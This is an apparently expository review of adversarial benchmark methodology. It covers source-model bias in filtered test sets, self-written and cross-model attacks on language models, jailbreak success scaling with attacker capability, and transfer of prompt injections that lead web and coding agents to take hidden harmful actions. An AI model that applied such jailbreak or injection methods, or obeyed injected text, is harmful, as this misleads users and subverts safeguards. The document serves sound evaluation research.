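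When the source and the target came from the same pretrained model, the target usually dropped several places in the ranking and never rose. Random errors would also push down the top models, which can only fall, but they would push models in the middle up about as often as down, and those models fell too. Being the source therefore lowers a model's rank, on top of the noise that affects every model.

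A ranking can also change when no questions are removed. *How Robust are Model Rankings* (Mishra and Arunkumar, 2021) kept every film review in a test of ten models but gave more weight to the difficult ones. It counted a review as easy if simple classifiers could label it from RoBERTa's representations, much as AFLite does. Eight of the ten models changed position.

### Questions that people write against a model

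When people write questions with immediate feedback from a model, the finished test set contains only questions that the model failed, even though nobody knows in advance which of its weaknesses they will find.

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used this method to build ANLI, a natural language inference dataset. A writer received a passage and a target label and had to write a statement that fitted the label but that the model would misclassify. The writer saw the model's probability for each label and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. If the model was wrong, at least two other people had to confirm the label before the example entered the test set.

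BERT was the source in the first round and RoBERTa in the second and third. The table compares versions of both models trained on the same data, SNLI and MNLI.

| | SNLI | Round 1 (source: BERT) | Round 2 (source: RoBERTa) | Round 3 (source: RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.3% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |

RoBERTa leads BERT by 1.3 points on SNLI and by 47.6 points on questions that people wrote against BERT. By the formula above, RoBERTa also fails 52.4% of the questions selected because BERT failed them. On the questions written against RoBERTa, BERT scores higher.

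The RoBERTa models that the writers worked against had more training data than the version in the table, but scored only 19.3% on round 2 and 20.4% on round 3. The three labels are equally common in the test sets, so guessing would score 33%, and a model that merely found the questions too hard should score about the same. These models did worse because the writers had kept only the statements that the models mislabeled. They still scored above 0% because Nie and colleagues had trained several copies with different random seeds and picked one at random for each attempt, so one copy could correctly label a statement that another had mislabeled.

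When Phang and colleagues ran their own models on ANLI, RoBERTa-Large again scored well below chance on rounds 2 and 3. Most other models scored near chance, and only the largest DeBERTa models did clearly better.

The reading-comprehension dataset AdversarialQA comes close to the example of two equally good models. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) asked people to write questions about Wikipedia passages that a model would answer wrongly. They collected separate sets against BERT, RoBERTa and an older model, BiDAF. They then trained fresh copies of BERT and RoBERTa on SQuAD, a standard reading-comprehension dataset, and tested them on the three sets. The scores are F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the words of the model's answer match those of the correct one.

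| | SQuAD | Questions written against BERT | Questions written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.9 | 35.9 | 28.9 |
| RoBERTa | 86.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |

The two models are almost level on SQuAD, and each does worse than the other on the questions written against it. The difference on RoBERTa's questions is only 2.2 points, but the same pattern appeared when Bartolo and colleagues trained both models on SQuAD and all three adversarial sets together.

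Some of a source model's failures are due to chance in a single training run. Each original model never gave the exact correct answer on its own set, because the set included only questions it had failed. Copies that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the training data gave the exact answer to 10.7% of the development questions for BiDAF, 19.7% for BERT and 15.7% for RoBERTa. Retraining therefore raises the score a little, but most of the selected questions remain difficult for the same kind of model.

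The rate at which writers fool a model is a more useful measurement than the model's score on the finished set. Writers succeeded in 59.4% of their attempts against BiDAF, 47.1% against BERT and 44.0% against RoBERTa, which plausibly ranks the models from weakest to strongest. Each model scores 0% on the finished set written against it, because the unsuccessful attempts have been removed. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), which presents an online platform for collecting data in this way, proposes using the error rate against human writers as a measure of a model's quality. Such comparisons are fair only if the writers are equally skilled and the passages equally difficult. For a fourth round of ANLI, Kiela and colleagues also used two models with different architectures, to keep the questions from being too closely tied to one of them.

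Results on these datasets suggest that the source model's performance drops more than that of other models, but Phang and colleagues draw no strong conclusion from them. Few such datasets exist because writing questions by hand is expensive. Only two of the datasets' source models, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, were among the 18 models they studied, and neither was among the strongest models, whose rankings filtering had distorted most.

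### Wrong and disputed answers

A model can also fail a question because the official answer is wrong. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 questions have a wrong answer key, and that model A answers all 20 correctly. All 20 are marked as errors, so faulty questions make up 2% of the full set but 10% of A's 200 failures. The share is larger for a stronger source model, because it makes fewer real errors. If it has only 50 recorded failures, including those 20, the share is 40%.

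The AFLite results fit this pattern. Five people labelled each MNLI validation question, and at least three had to agree, so average agreement could not be lower than 60%. It was 88.5% on the full set, but Phang and colleagues found that it was only 73.2% on the questions left after filtering with the strongest source model. On the questions that the filter removed in its first round, agreement was about 91%, regardless of the source model.

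Some sentence pairs are ambiguous, so careful readers can disagree about them even when the label isn't wrong. But ordinary accuracy counts only the majority label as correct, so comparisons between models on a strongly filtered set depend heavily on questions that people disagree about. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for these questions and testing whether a model can predict how people's answers are distributed.

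Human checks reduce the problem when people write the questions. Over the three rounds of ANLI, the model disagreed with the writer on 18.54% of examples, but other people confirmed the error on only 9.52% of all examples, so nearly half of the apparent model errors were unconfirmed. An expert who later reviewed 500 examples from each round found quality problems in 3% to 4%. For AdversarialQA, Bartolo and colleagues discarded questions that none of three other people could answer. That removed about 12% of the questions written against BiDAF and 17% of those written against RoBERTa. Even on the remaining questions, people's F1 score was lower on the set written against RoBERTa (73.7) than on the set written against BiDAF (78.5).

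Newer tests still contain faulty questions. *Humanity's Last Exam*, from Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), has 2,500 expert-written questions, and its organisers rejected submissions that leading models could answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 of the exam's physics questions and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. Without an unfiltered version for comparison, nobody can tell how many of the 16 are there because of the selection. But 16% is about the rate one would expect from the arithmetic, given a small initial number of errors.

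### Why people still build such sets

When most models score above 90% on a test, their scores no longer distinguish them very well. Choosing questions that one model failed fixes this, and it makes the test harder for other models too. In the SNLI experiment, choosing questions that ESIM failed lowered RoBERTa's score by 13.7 points, even though ESIM was by far the weakest source model.

The filter also removes some of the shortcuts it is meant to remove. When RoBERTa sees only the second sentence, its accuracy drops from 72.0% on the full SNLI to 48.5% on the version filtered with RoBERTa. People lose 10.3 points on that version, while RoBERTa with both sentences loses 30.0, so the remaining questions are not equally harder for both. Le Bras and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on a filtered third of the data and tested it on HANS, a dataset designed to expose models that rely on overlapping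 words. On one type of question, its accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 28.2% after training on all the data. This suggests that many of the removed examples had been teaching the model shortcuts.

These are good reasons to use selected questions as a hard test, but it's still unfair to use those questions to rank the source model against others. Phang and colleagues still consider the approach viable, and advise researchers to test a wide range of models and to avoid measuring a set's difficulty with the model used to select its questions. They suggest that combining several source models could spread the penalty more evenly, although it wouldn't resolve disputed labels.

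### Source models in recent benchmarks

Benchmark developers still select questions that specific models fail. *Humanity's Last Exam* filtered its questions against models including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. These models score low on it partly because of this selection, so comparing them with later models exaggerates progress. In the earlier example, replacing A with B would raise the score from 0% to 50% or 80%, even though the two models are equally accurate.

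For *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) selected whole tasks rather than single questions. They revised each of 23 reasoning tasks until two Gemini models both scored below 70%. They usually looked only at the scores, but sometimes also studied how a model solved a task. One model evaluated long logical expressions by treating them as Python code, so the researchers added statements in ordinary language to the expressions. A 70% ceiling on a task should distort comparisons less than keeping only failed questions, though changes aimed at one model's method may still affect that model most.

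Other benchmarks use two source models. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a test for AI research assistants, drops a multiple-choice question only if GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet both answer it correctly. This is the milder of the two rules in the arithmetic above. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business judgment, uses models from different families and caps their average score over five attempts at 60%. Averaging makes a question less likely to get in because of one unlucky answer.

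Benchmarks also differ in how they treat source models in the final comparison. For *FrontierScience*, a set of expert-written science problems, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) discarded or revised questions that OpenAI's internal models answered correctly, and warn that the benchmark is probably biased against those models. The ranking still includes OpenAI's models, with no adjustment. In OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025), GPT-5.2 leads Gemini 3 Pro by 77% to 76% on the olympiad-style questions. If GPT-5.2 resembles the internal models, its true lead may be larger, but outsiders can't calculate how much larger without knowing which models OpenAI used and which questions were removed.

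*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) selects questions using different models from the ones it compares. Its test of factual knowledge keeps only questions that five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, all failed to answer without a search tool. The evaluated models are proprietary, so none is guaranteed a score of zero. But a proprietary model that shares training data or design with one of the five will probably share more of its errors, so the selection will lower its score more than its rivals' scores. *The FACTS Leaderboard* therefore goes too far in calling this filtering unbiased.

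*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, includes its source models in the comparison but marks them with an asterisk. Its developers feared the opposite bias, that models from the five families used in filtering would get inflated safety scores. Excluding the Claude and GPT families, the eight remaining models from the filtering families averaged 5.96, compared with 6.17 for three models from other families, so there was no general advantage. But three outside models are a weak control, because any difference could reflect how safe the models are. The developers also compared a source model with its close relatives, which is more informative because those models are more alike.

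## What happens when language models write the misleading prompts themselves?

People wrote the questions in ANLI and AdversarialQA. A language model can write misleading prompts much more cheaply, including prompts to test itself. The result then depends on both how well the attacker writes and how well the target resists. In a self-test, the attacker and the target are the same model, so a low attack success rate can mean that the model is robust or that it is bad at writing attacks.

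### Self-written hints in ASSERT

For *ASSERT*, Mei and colleagues started from SafeText, which pairs everyday situations with safe or physically dangerous advice. The dangerous advice contains no openly violent words, so a model needs some common sense to recognise it. For each of the 370 unsafe items, they asked an attacker model, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, for five benefits of following the advice. They then asked a target model whether to follow the advice, adding one of these benefits as a hint. The correct answer is always no. One item suggests leaving bacon on the kitchen counter for two days to improve its flavour. GPT-4 wrote a hint about the more concentrated taste and, when given that hint, called the advice safe.

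Mei and colleagues discarded a reply if the attacker answered that the advice had no benefits. Expert annotators then checked that each remaining hint described a benefit rather than a safer alternative or a warning. Of a possible 1,850 hints per attacker, 1,835 remained from GPT-3.5 but only 1,068 from GPT-4, which often answered that there were no benefits.

In the zero-shot condition, the target model receives only the question and the hint. In the four-shot condition, it first receives four examples in which a hint leads to a wrong answer, as if a user had already been steering the conversation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each tested on hints they had written themselves, in both conditions. The first column of the table is calculated from the increases in error that Mei and colleagues report.

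| Tested on its own hints | Error without hints | Zero-shot error | Four-shot error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 6% | 13.6% | 51.5% |
| GPT-4 | about 2.5% | 19.8% | 33.1% |

GPT-4 does worse than GPT-3.5 in the zero-shot condition and better in the four-shot condition. These scores aren't directly comparable, because the two models received different hints about partly different items. The effect within each model is clearer. Paraphrasing the unsafe questions changed GPT-4's accuracy by less than one point, but hints it wrote itself raised its error by 17 points even without the misleading examples.

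Every item in the hint test is unsafe, so a model that rejected all advice would have a 0% error rate. A low error rate could therefore come from blanket caution. SafeText also has 1,095 safe items that could be used to check for this, but Mei and colleagues didn't write hints for them.

### Did the cross-model attacks work better?

Mei and colleagues also gave the hints to Alpaca and Vicuna, two smaller open models. They concluded that cross-model attacks are at least as effective as self-adversarial ones. The four-shot errors form an incomplete matrix:

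| Hints written by | Tested on GPT-3.5 | Tested on GPT-4 | Tested on Alpaca | Tested on Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 51.5% | – | 53.5% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4 | – | 33.1% | 58.9% | 66.2% printed, about 55% recalculated |
| Alpaca | – | – | – | – |
| Vicuna | – | – | – | – |

To test the conclusion, we need a target that was given both its own hints and another model's, but the results include no such target. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were given only their own hints, and Alpaca and Vicuna never wrote any.

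The rows compare different targets on the same hints. On GPT-3.5's hints, Alpaca did slightly worse than GPT-3.5, but Vicuna did almost 12 points better, which doesn't fit the conclusion. On GPT-4's hints, both smaller models did much worse than GPT-4. That may only mean they are less robust than GPT-4, and it doesn't show whether they would do better or worse on their own hints.

The reported increases in error don't settle the question either, because they appear to be measured from the error without hints of the attacker, GPT-3.5, rather than that of the target model. On GPT-3.5's hints, the increases are 47.3 points for Alpaca and 33.7 for Vicuna. Subtracting them from the errors in the table gives errors without hints of 6.2% and 6.0%, almost the same as GPT-3.5's 5.9%. The match also holds within each of the four subject areas, and for household advice all three models are at 3.1%.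 Three different models are unlikely to agree so closely in every area. If Alpaca and Vicuna make more mistakes than GPT-3.5 without hints, which seems likely, the hints did less damage than the reported increases suggest.

The 66.2% error rate printed for Vicuna on GPT-4's hints is probably a mistake. The increase printed next to it, 52.8 points, implies an error rate of about 55%. Averaging the results for the four subject areas, weighted by the number of hints in each, gives 55.3%. The same calculation reproduces the other three cross-model totals to within about 0.2 points.

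This correction changes the ranking. With the uncorrected figure of 66.2%, Vicuna looks more robust than Alpaca on GPT-3.5's hints but less robust on GPT-4's. With the corrected figure of 55.3%, it is more robust on both.

The matrix shows that a target's error rate depends on which model wrote the hints. Vicuna's rises from 39.7% with GPT-3.5's hints to about 55% with GPT-4's, with increases of 14 to 20 points in every subject area. Alpaca's overall error rate rises by about 5 points. GPT-4 may have written more convincing hints. But it also wrote them mainly for advice in which it could identify some benefit, and such advice may be easier to present as safe. Comparing only the items for which both models wrote hints would help separate these explanations.

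### Models that attack themselves and each other

Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM can Fool Itself*, provide the comparison that *ASSERT* lacks. They took sentences from standard language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and asked a model to rewrite them so that they kept their meaning but the model itself would mislabel them. An automatic filter rejected versions that were too different from the original. The model wrote up to nine versions of each sentence, and a self-attack counted as successful if any of them worked. They then tried the altered sentences on other models. The table gives average attack success rates for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta.

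| Sentences rewritten by | Tested on GPT-3.5 | Tested on Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 48.3% | 64.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 38.2% | 50.8% |

Both GPT-3.5 and Llama failed more often on sentences written by GPT-3.5 than on sentences written by Llama. Self-written attacks were therefore more effective than cross-model attacks against GPT-3.5 but not against Llama, so neither kind works better in general.

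The two self-tests also hide most of the difference in robustness, with the models only 2.5 points apart. When both are tested on the same sentences, Llama fails more often than GPT-3.5 by 13 to 17 points. Llama was easier to fool but also worse at fooling other models, and these two weaknesses largely cancelled out in its self-test.

These results call for some caution because the two attackers received different instructions. GPT-3.5's included examples of successful rewriting and Llama's didn't; each attacker used the version that worked better in its self-test. The filter was also automatic, so some rewritten sentences may have changed meaning enough to need a different label.

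Xu and colleagues also tested both models on two fixed sets. GPT-3.5's failure rate was 25.5% on AdvGLUE, which contains attacks made on older BERT-type models, and 6.6% on AdvGLUE++, which contains attacks made on Alpaca, Vicuna and a related model. The researchers argue that such fixed sets can't properly measure a newer model's robustness. That criticism is fair, but the higher figure for self-written attacks is due in large part to the nine tries. No single type of rewriting succeeded against GPT-3.5 more than 17.0% of the time on average, which is below the rate for AdvGLUE. The AdvGLUE++ figure is low partly because the filter rejected many of its examples, and a rejected example counts as a failed attack.

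A later study, *Evaluating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Modern Large Language Models* (Perel, 2025), tried the same design on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model produce content that its rules forbid. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini attacked themselves and each other in 320 trials, half of them self-attacks and half cross-attacks, spread evenly over four types of attack. Self-attacks and cross-attacks each succeeded in 57 of 160 trials (35.625%), although the abstract calls the cross-attacks "particularly effective".

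With 160 trials in each condition, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage for either condition. Perel reports severity grades from 1 to 5 for successful attacks, but doesn't say whether a person or a model assigned them. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of how failed attacks were scored, which makes the average severities of 1.96 for Gemini and 2.16 for GPT-4o mini hard to interpret.

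Still, averaging over both models can isolate any special effect of a model attacking itself. In a two-by-two matrix, the self-attacks include each model once as attacker and once as target, and so do the cross-attacks. If attacking skill and resistance simply add up, they cancel when we compare the two averages, leaving only that special effect. Perel's averages are equal. In the matrix from Xu and colleagues, the self-attacks average 49.6% and the cross-attacks 51.5%. The study of *Call of Cthulhu* referees also found no systematic effect of a model's own family. These experiments are small, but they all suggest that a model's self-test score is unusual mainly because of how good an attacker the model is.

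### What a self-test measures when capability matters

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied attacking skill on a much larger scale, testing more than 600 pairings of 22 attackers and 29 targets with four attack methods. The attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and a request counted as a success if any attempt worked. A judge model that took no part in the attacks decided whether each attempt had worked. In three of the four methods, the attacker revised its prompts after seeing the target's replies, so the attacks were developed against the same model they were tested on.

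Panfilov and colleagues measured general capability by each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in many subjects. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score. More capable targets were harder to break, and success dropped sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker. Four early Llama models were much more robust than expected from their scores. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that these models' safety training was unusually intensive.

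For each target, they fitted a curve that predicts the attack success rate from the gap in capability:

gap = logit(attacker's exam score) − logit(target's exam score)

logit(attack success rate) = k × gap + b

Here logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which converts a percentage into a number that can take any value. The slope k describes how much the gap matters for this target, and b describes how well the target resists an equally capable attacker.

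In a self-test, the two exam scores are the same and the gap is zero. The term with k disappears, which leaves

attack success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b))

The fitted values of b predict that attacks by an equally capable model succeed about 94% of the time against Qwen2.5-72B, 14% against Llama-3-8B and 2% against Llama-2-7B, although the curve fits Llama-2-7B poorly. A self-test can therefore reveal differences in how well models resist an equally capable attacker. But it leaves out the effect of a capability gap, which matters when a model faces other attackers.

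Take two invented models with exam scores of 40% and 60%, and suppose that k = 2 and b = 0 for both. The formula then gives these success rates:

| Attacker | Tested on the weaker model | Tested on the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 50% | 16.5% |
| Stronger model | 83.5% | 50% |

Both models score 50% when tested on their own attacks, but when they face the same attacker, the stronger model scores 33.5 percentage points better, whichever attacker is used. The weaker model's self-test also doesn't show that a better attacker would succeed against it 83.5% of the time.

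That gap grows after a model's release, as more capable attackers become available. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a substantially stronger open-weight model comes out. Repeating a self-test wouldn't help, because neither the attacker nor the target would have changed.

A new model that is more capable than all others poses the opposite problem, because every other attacker may be too weak. In the study, all the attackers scored lower on the exam than OpenAI's o3. Extending o3's curve to a gap of zero predicts a success rate of about 67%, but this estimate is rough because the curve fits loosely and no attacker came close to that point. Still, a self-test, or a test with an attacker of similar ability, may find failures in such a model that older attackers would miss.

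Exam scores are an imperfect measure of attacking skill. Attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy than with their scores in science and mathematics. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers may rely on persuasion, though a correlation with a multiple-choice exam can't show this directly. Success rates also depend on the requests. Every attacker did better on a second set of harmful requests, though the relation between capability and success stayed similar.

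In many of these attacks, a model also grades the attempts as they are made. Panfilov and colleagues kept the attacker fixed and varied the grader. The choice of grader made almost no difference when they counted all 25 attempts, but better graders led to higher success rates when they counted only the attempt the grader ranked highest. The result of a self-test that keeps only the attack the model ranks highest therefore also depends on how well the model can identify the best one.

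### When the attacker refuses or writes weak attacks

Safety-trained models usually refuse to take part in red-teaming, so Panfilov and colleagues fine-tuned their attackers to remove the safety training. Their curves therefore describe attackers that do not refuse. If a model that still has its safety training is used to attack itself, the attack success rate may be far lower than the curves predict.

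*Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) shows how much attackers can differ without this step. Four reasoning models held ten-turn conversations with nine targets to obtain answers to 70 harmful requests. GPT-4.1, Grok 3 (also a target) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (also an attacker and a target) graded the replies. The table gives the share of requests for which each attacker got an answer with the highest harm grade from at least one target.

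| Attacker | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.0% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.9% |

Qwen3 235B is a large reasoning model, so its result probably wasn't due to a lack of general capability. It often revealed its plan to the target, and sometimes it confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes withdrew from a conversation on ethical grounds, but usually only after it had succeeded. A tester who used Qwen3 as the only attacker would have found all nine targets fairly safe. *ATTCK-R* (2026), a more recent study of jailbreaks, likewise reports that most of the instruction-tuned models it tried refused to act as attackers, and that some produced correctly formatted replies with no real attack in them.

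When a model refuses to write attacks on itself, the measured attack success rate falls even if the model is no more robust. Suppose a tester asks a model for 100 attacks on itself. The model writes 80 genuine ones, of which 40 work, so the success rate is 40% of the attacks requested. After further safety training, it writes only 20 genuine attacks, of which 10 work. The success rate is now 10%, although half of the genuine attacks still succeed.

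Leaving the refusals out gives 50% both times, but the 20 attacks that the model still wrote may differ from the 60 that it now refuses to write. The 20 could be milder and less likely to work, or they could concern subjects that the model does not recognize as dangerous and is therefore most likely to answer harmfully.

The two studies of self-written text handle missing attacks differently. Xu and colleagues count a rejected sentence as a failed attack, while Mei and colleagues, in *ASSERT*, leave missing hints out of the total. If we count those missing hints as failed attacks too, GPT-4's four-shot error on its own hints drops from 33.1% to 19.1%. GPT-3.5's barely changes, from 51.5% to 51.1%, because it almost always supplied a hint. The gap between the models grows from 18 to 32 points, entirely because GPT-4 supplied fewer hints as the attacker.

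Refusing to write attacks may be desirable in itself, but it doesn't protect a model from attacks that somebody else writes. A real attacker can use a model that refuses less often, or remove the safety training from an open one. A developer can similarly use a version of the target without safety training as the attacker. This version would have nearly the same capability but be much less likely to refuse. In the experiments by Panfilov and colleagues, removing the safety training changed exam scores by at most four points.

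A model that agrees to write attacks can still write poor ones. *TF-Attack* (2024) criticises the method of Xu and colleagues on the grounds that a model may not carry out the whole task properly. Xu and colleagues' own results contain an example. When they added examples to the instructions, GPT-3.5's success rate against itself rose from 42.5% to 48.3%, but Llama 2 7B's fell from 50.8% to 40.1%. Llama had copied a meaningless symbol from the format of the examples into its sentences, and the filter rejected many of them. Someone who saw only the lower figure might think Llama had become more robust, when it had misunderstood its instructions.

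Training could make a model better at attacking itself. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose rewarding a model for writing prompts that make it break a given rule. Refusals and harmless prompts would get no reward, so training would discourage them. They give no experimental results for this proposal.

### Shared blind spots

A model may also fail to expose a weakness that it can't recognize. If it wrongly treats a piece of advice as harmless, it may not write a test about it, and if it also grades the answers, it may mark the harmful answer as correct. *ASSERT* took its items from an existing dataset whose labels didn't depend on the model under test, which prevents this grading error. The dataset also makes gaps in coverage less likely than in a test where the model chooses its own subjects, because the attacker had to address every item.

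There is some evidence that models write attacks that are already familiar to them. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) uses perplexity to measure how predictable different attacks are to a model. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely options. The base model's own attacks had a perplexity of 8.6, compared with 20.0 and 24.7 for attacks by two versions trained to attack. But a model's own text nearly always has low perplexity for that model, so this result alone doesn't show that the base model's attacks missed any serious weakness. On a separate measure of diversity, the first trained attacker's prompts scored only 4% higher than the base model's.

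A model might also be better than other models at finding wording that it responds to itself. Perel suggests this because self-attacks did better than cross-attacks in two of the four attack types. Since the totals were equal, self-attacks must have done worse in the other two types combined. With so few trials, these differences could be due to chance.

Even equal success rates wouldn't rule out blind spots. Suppose a model has 100 weaknesses and finds 30 of them itself, while another model finds a different 30. Both attackers score the same, but together they find twice as many weaknesses as either alone. To detect this, a tester has to compare which weaknesses each attacker found, and the averages in these studies don't show that.

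Using a different model to write the attacks helps only if it overlooks different failures than the target does, and models from different developers can share weaknesses. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, Peng, Rong and colleagues (2026) found weaknesses in open models that also affected GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. An attacker from another model family may therefore miss some of the same failures the target would miss if it wrote the attacks itself.

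## Do attacks found on one model work on others, and in which direction?

Models from different developers share some weaknesses, so an attack found on one often works on another. Attacks usually transfer from a robust model to weaker ones but often fail in the other direction. This difference comes partly from the attacks themselves and partly from how researchers calculate transfer.

### The injection competition and its rerun

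Dziemian and colleagues describe a prompt injection competition with 41 scenarios. In each, an agent handled messages, worked on code or operated a web page, and the participant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its reply gave the user no hint of it. Participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

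For the rerun, the organisers took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, which gave them 2,679. They ran each attack once on all 13 models and on two new ones, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 without extended reasoning. (Four models can't process images, so they faced only 2,449 of the attacks.)

| Attacks that had broken | Number | Success on other models |
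|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% on Opus 4.5, over 10% on all others |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

The difference between the first and last rows is far too large to be chance, but the figures are rough. With only 44 attacks, a 44% success rate has a margin of error of about 15 points.

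### Why attacks fail on the model they came from

The diagonal of the matrix, which shows how often attacks worked again on their source model, was well below 100%, even though every attack in the rerun had already worked on that model. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half of their own attacks worked again, similar to the result for weaker models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same attack can succeed once and fail the next time. In some scenarios a second language model simulated the output of the agent's tools, which added more variation. Participants could make several attempts before submitting one for judging, so the successful attacks include some that worked by chance.

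Suppose participants try 100 reliable attacks, which work 80% of the time, and 900 unreliable ones, which work 10% of the time. They will record 80 + 90 = 170 successes. If the organisers rerun those 170 attacks on the same model, they should expect 64 + 9 = 73 successes, or 43%. Most of the attacks fail on the rerun because more than half of the recorded successes came from unreliable attacks, not because the model has become more robust.

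A transfer rate should therefore be compared with the rate at which the attacks work again on the source model, not with 100%. If 60% of a model's attacks work again on that model and 45% work on another, they are three quarters as effective on the second model as on the first. Dziemian and colleagues would have preferred to run each attack several times per model, to separate reliable attacks from those that succeeded by chance, but the size of the competition made this impractical.

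### What weak sources do to the totals

Most of the 2,679 attacks in the pool came from weak source models, because people found more successful attacks on them. The seven models outside the Claude, GPT and Grok families accounted for 1,888 of the attacks (70%), while Opus 4.5 accounted for less than 2%. A model's overall failure rate on the pool therefore mostly measures how well it resists attacks that succeeded against weak models. Gemini 3 Pro failed on 16% of the whole pool, but on at least 44% of the attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5.

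The totals also include each model's own attacks. Opus failed on 2.5% of the pool, or about 67 attacks. At least 22 of its own 44 attacks worked again, so they account for at least about a third of its failures. Without them, its failure rate would be at most 1.7%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the most vulnerable model in the competition, but in the rerun it failed less often (45%) than Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%). The competition rate depends on how easily people found working attacks, whereas the rerun used attacks that had already worked on some model.

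The mix of tasks probably also matters. In the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro was weakest when operating a computer through its screen, where 16.2% of attempts succeeded. Only 230 of the rerun attacks (9%) required image support, which these scenarios need. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied 344 of the rerun attacks, more than any other model, which should have made its rerun result worse, so its own attacks can't explain the change in its position.

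Those 344 attacks complicate the comparison with Gemini 3 Pro, which was never a source of attacks. But even if all of them had worked again on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it would still have failed on about 37% of the remaining attacks, while Gemini 3 Pro can't have failed on more than about 18% of them. Most of the improvement is therefore real, at least on this kind of attack.

### The same injections on six models

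In a competition, each model faces different attacks by different people. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on the same 630 injections, which combined each of 18 ordinary tasks with each of 35 attack templates. The tests used copies of websites such as Gmail and LinkedIn, and an injection succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link.

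They treat a model as the source of every injection that succeeded on it. The matrix below gives the share of those injections that also succeeded on each other model. Some counts in the second column are calculated from the published percentages.

| Injections that worked on | Number (of 630) | Tested on GPT-5 | Tested on Claude | Tested on Gemini | Tested on GPT-OSS | Tested on DeepSeek | Tested on Llama |
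|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | – | 90.0% | 78.8% | 81.2% | 88.8% | 73.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 128 | 56.2% | – | 71.9% | 69.5% | 83.6% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 32.8% | 47.9% | – | 59.9% | 76.0% | 39.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 171 | 38.0% | 52.0% | 67.3% | – | 76.0% | 41.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 273 | 26.0% | 39.2% | 53.5% | 47.6% | – | 29.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 104 | 56.7% | 77.9% | 72.1% | 68.3% | 76.9% | – |

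Injections that worked on GPT-5 transferred 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1. Korgul and colleagues conclude that injections that work on more robust models transfer better.

However, the difference in direction follows from the arithmetic. Because every model faced the same injections, each pair of models has a single number of shared successes:

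transfer from A to B = injections that work on both ÷ injections that work on A

Eighty injections worked on GPT-5, 273 worked on DeepSeek-R1, and 71 worked on both. So 88.8% of the injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on DeepSeek-R1, but only 26.0% of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1 also worked on GPT-5. Because only 80 injections worked on GPT-5, the second figure could not have exceeded 29.3%. The 26.0% is close to that maximum, so it does not by itself indicate poor transfer.

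Dividing the transfer rate by the attack success rate against the target on all 630 injections shows whether two models share weaknesses. The ratio is about 2.05 both from GPT-5 to DeepSeek (88.8 ÷ 43.3) and from DeepSeek to GPT-5 (26.0 ÷ 12.7). The two directions always agree when both models face the same attacks. Across all the pairs, the ratio ranges from about 1.8 to 4.5, so models fail on the same injections much more often than chance would predict.

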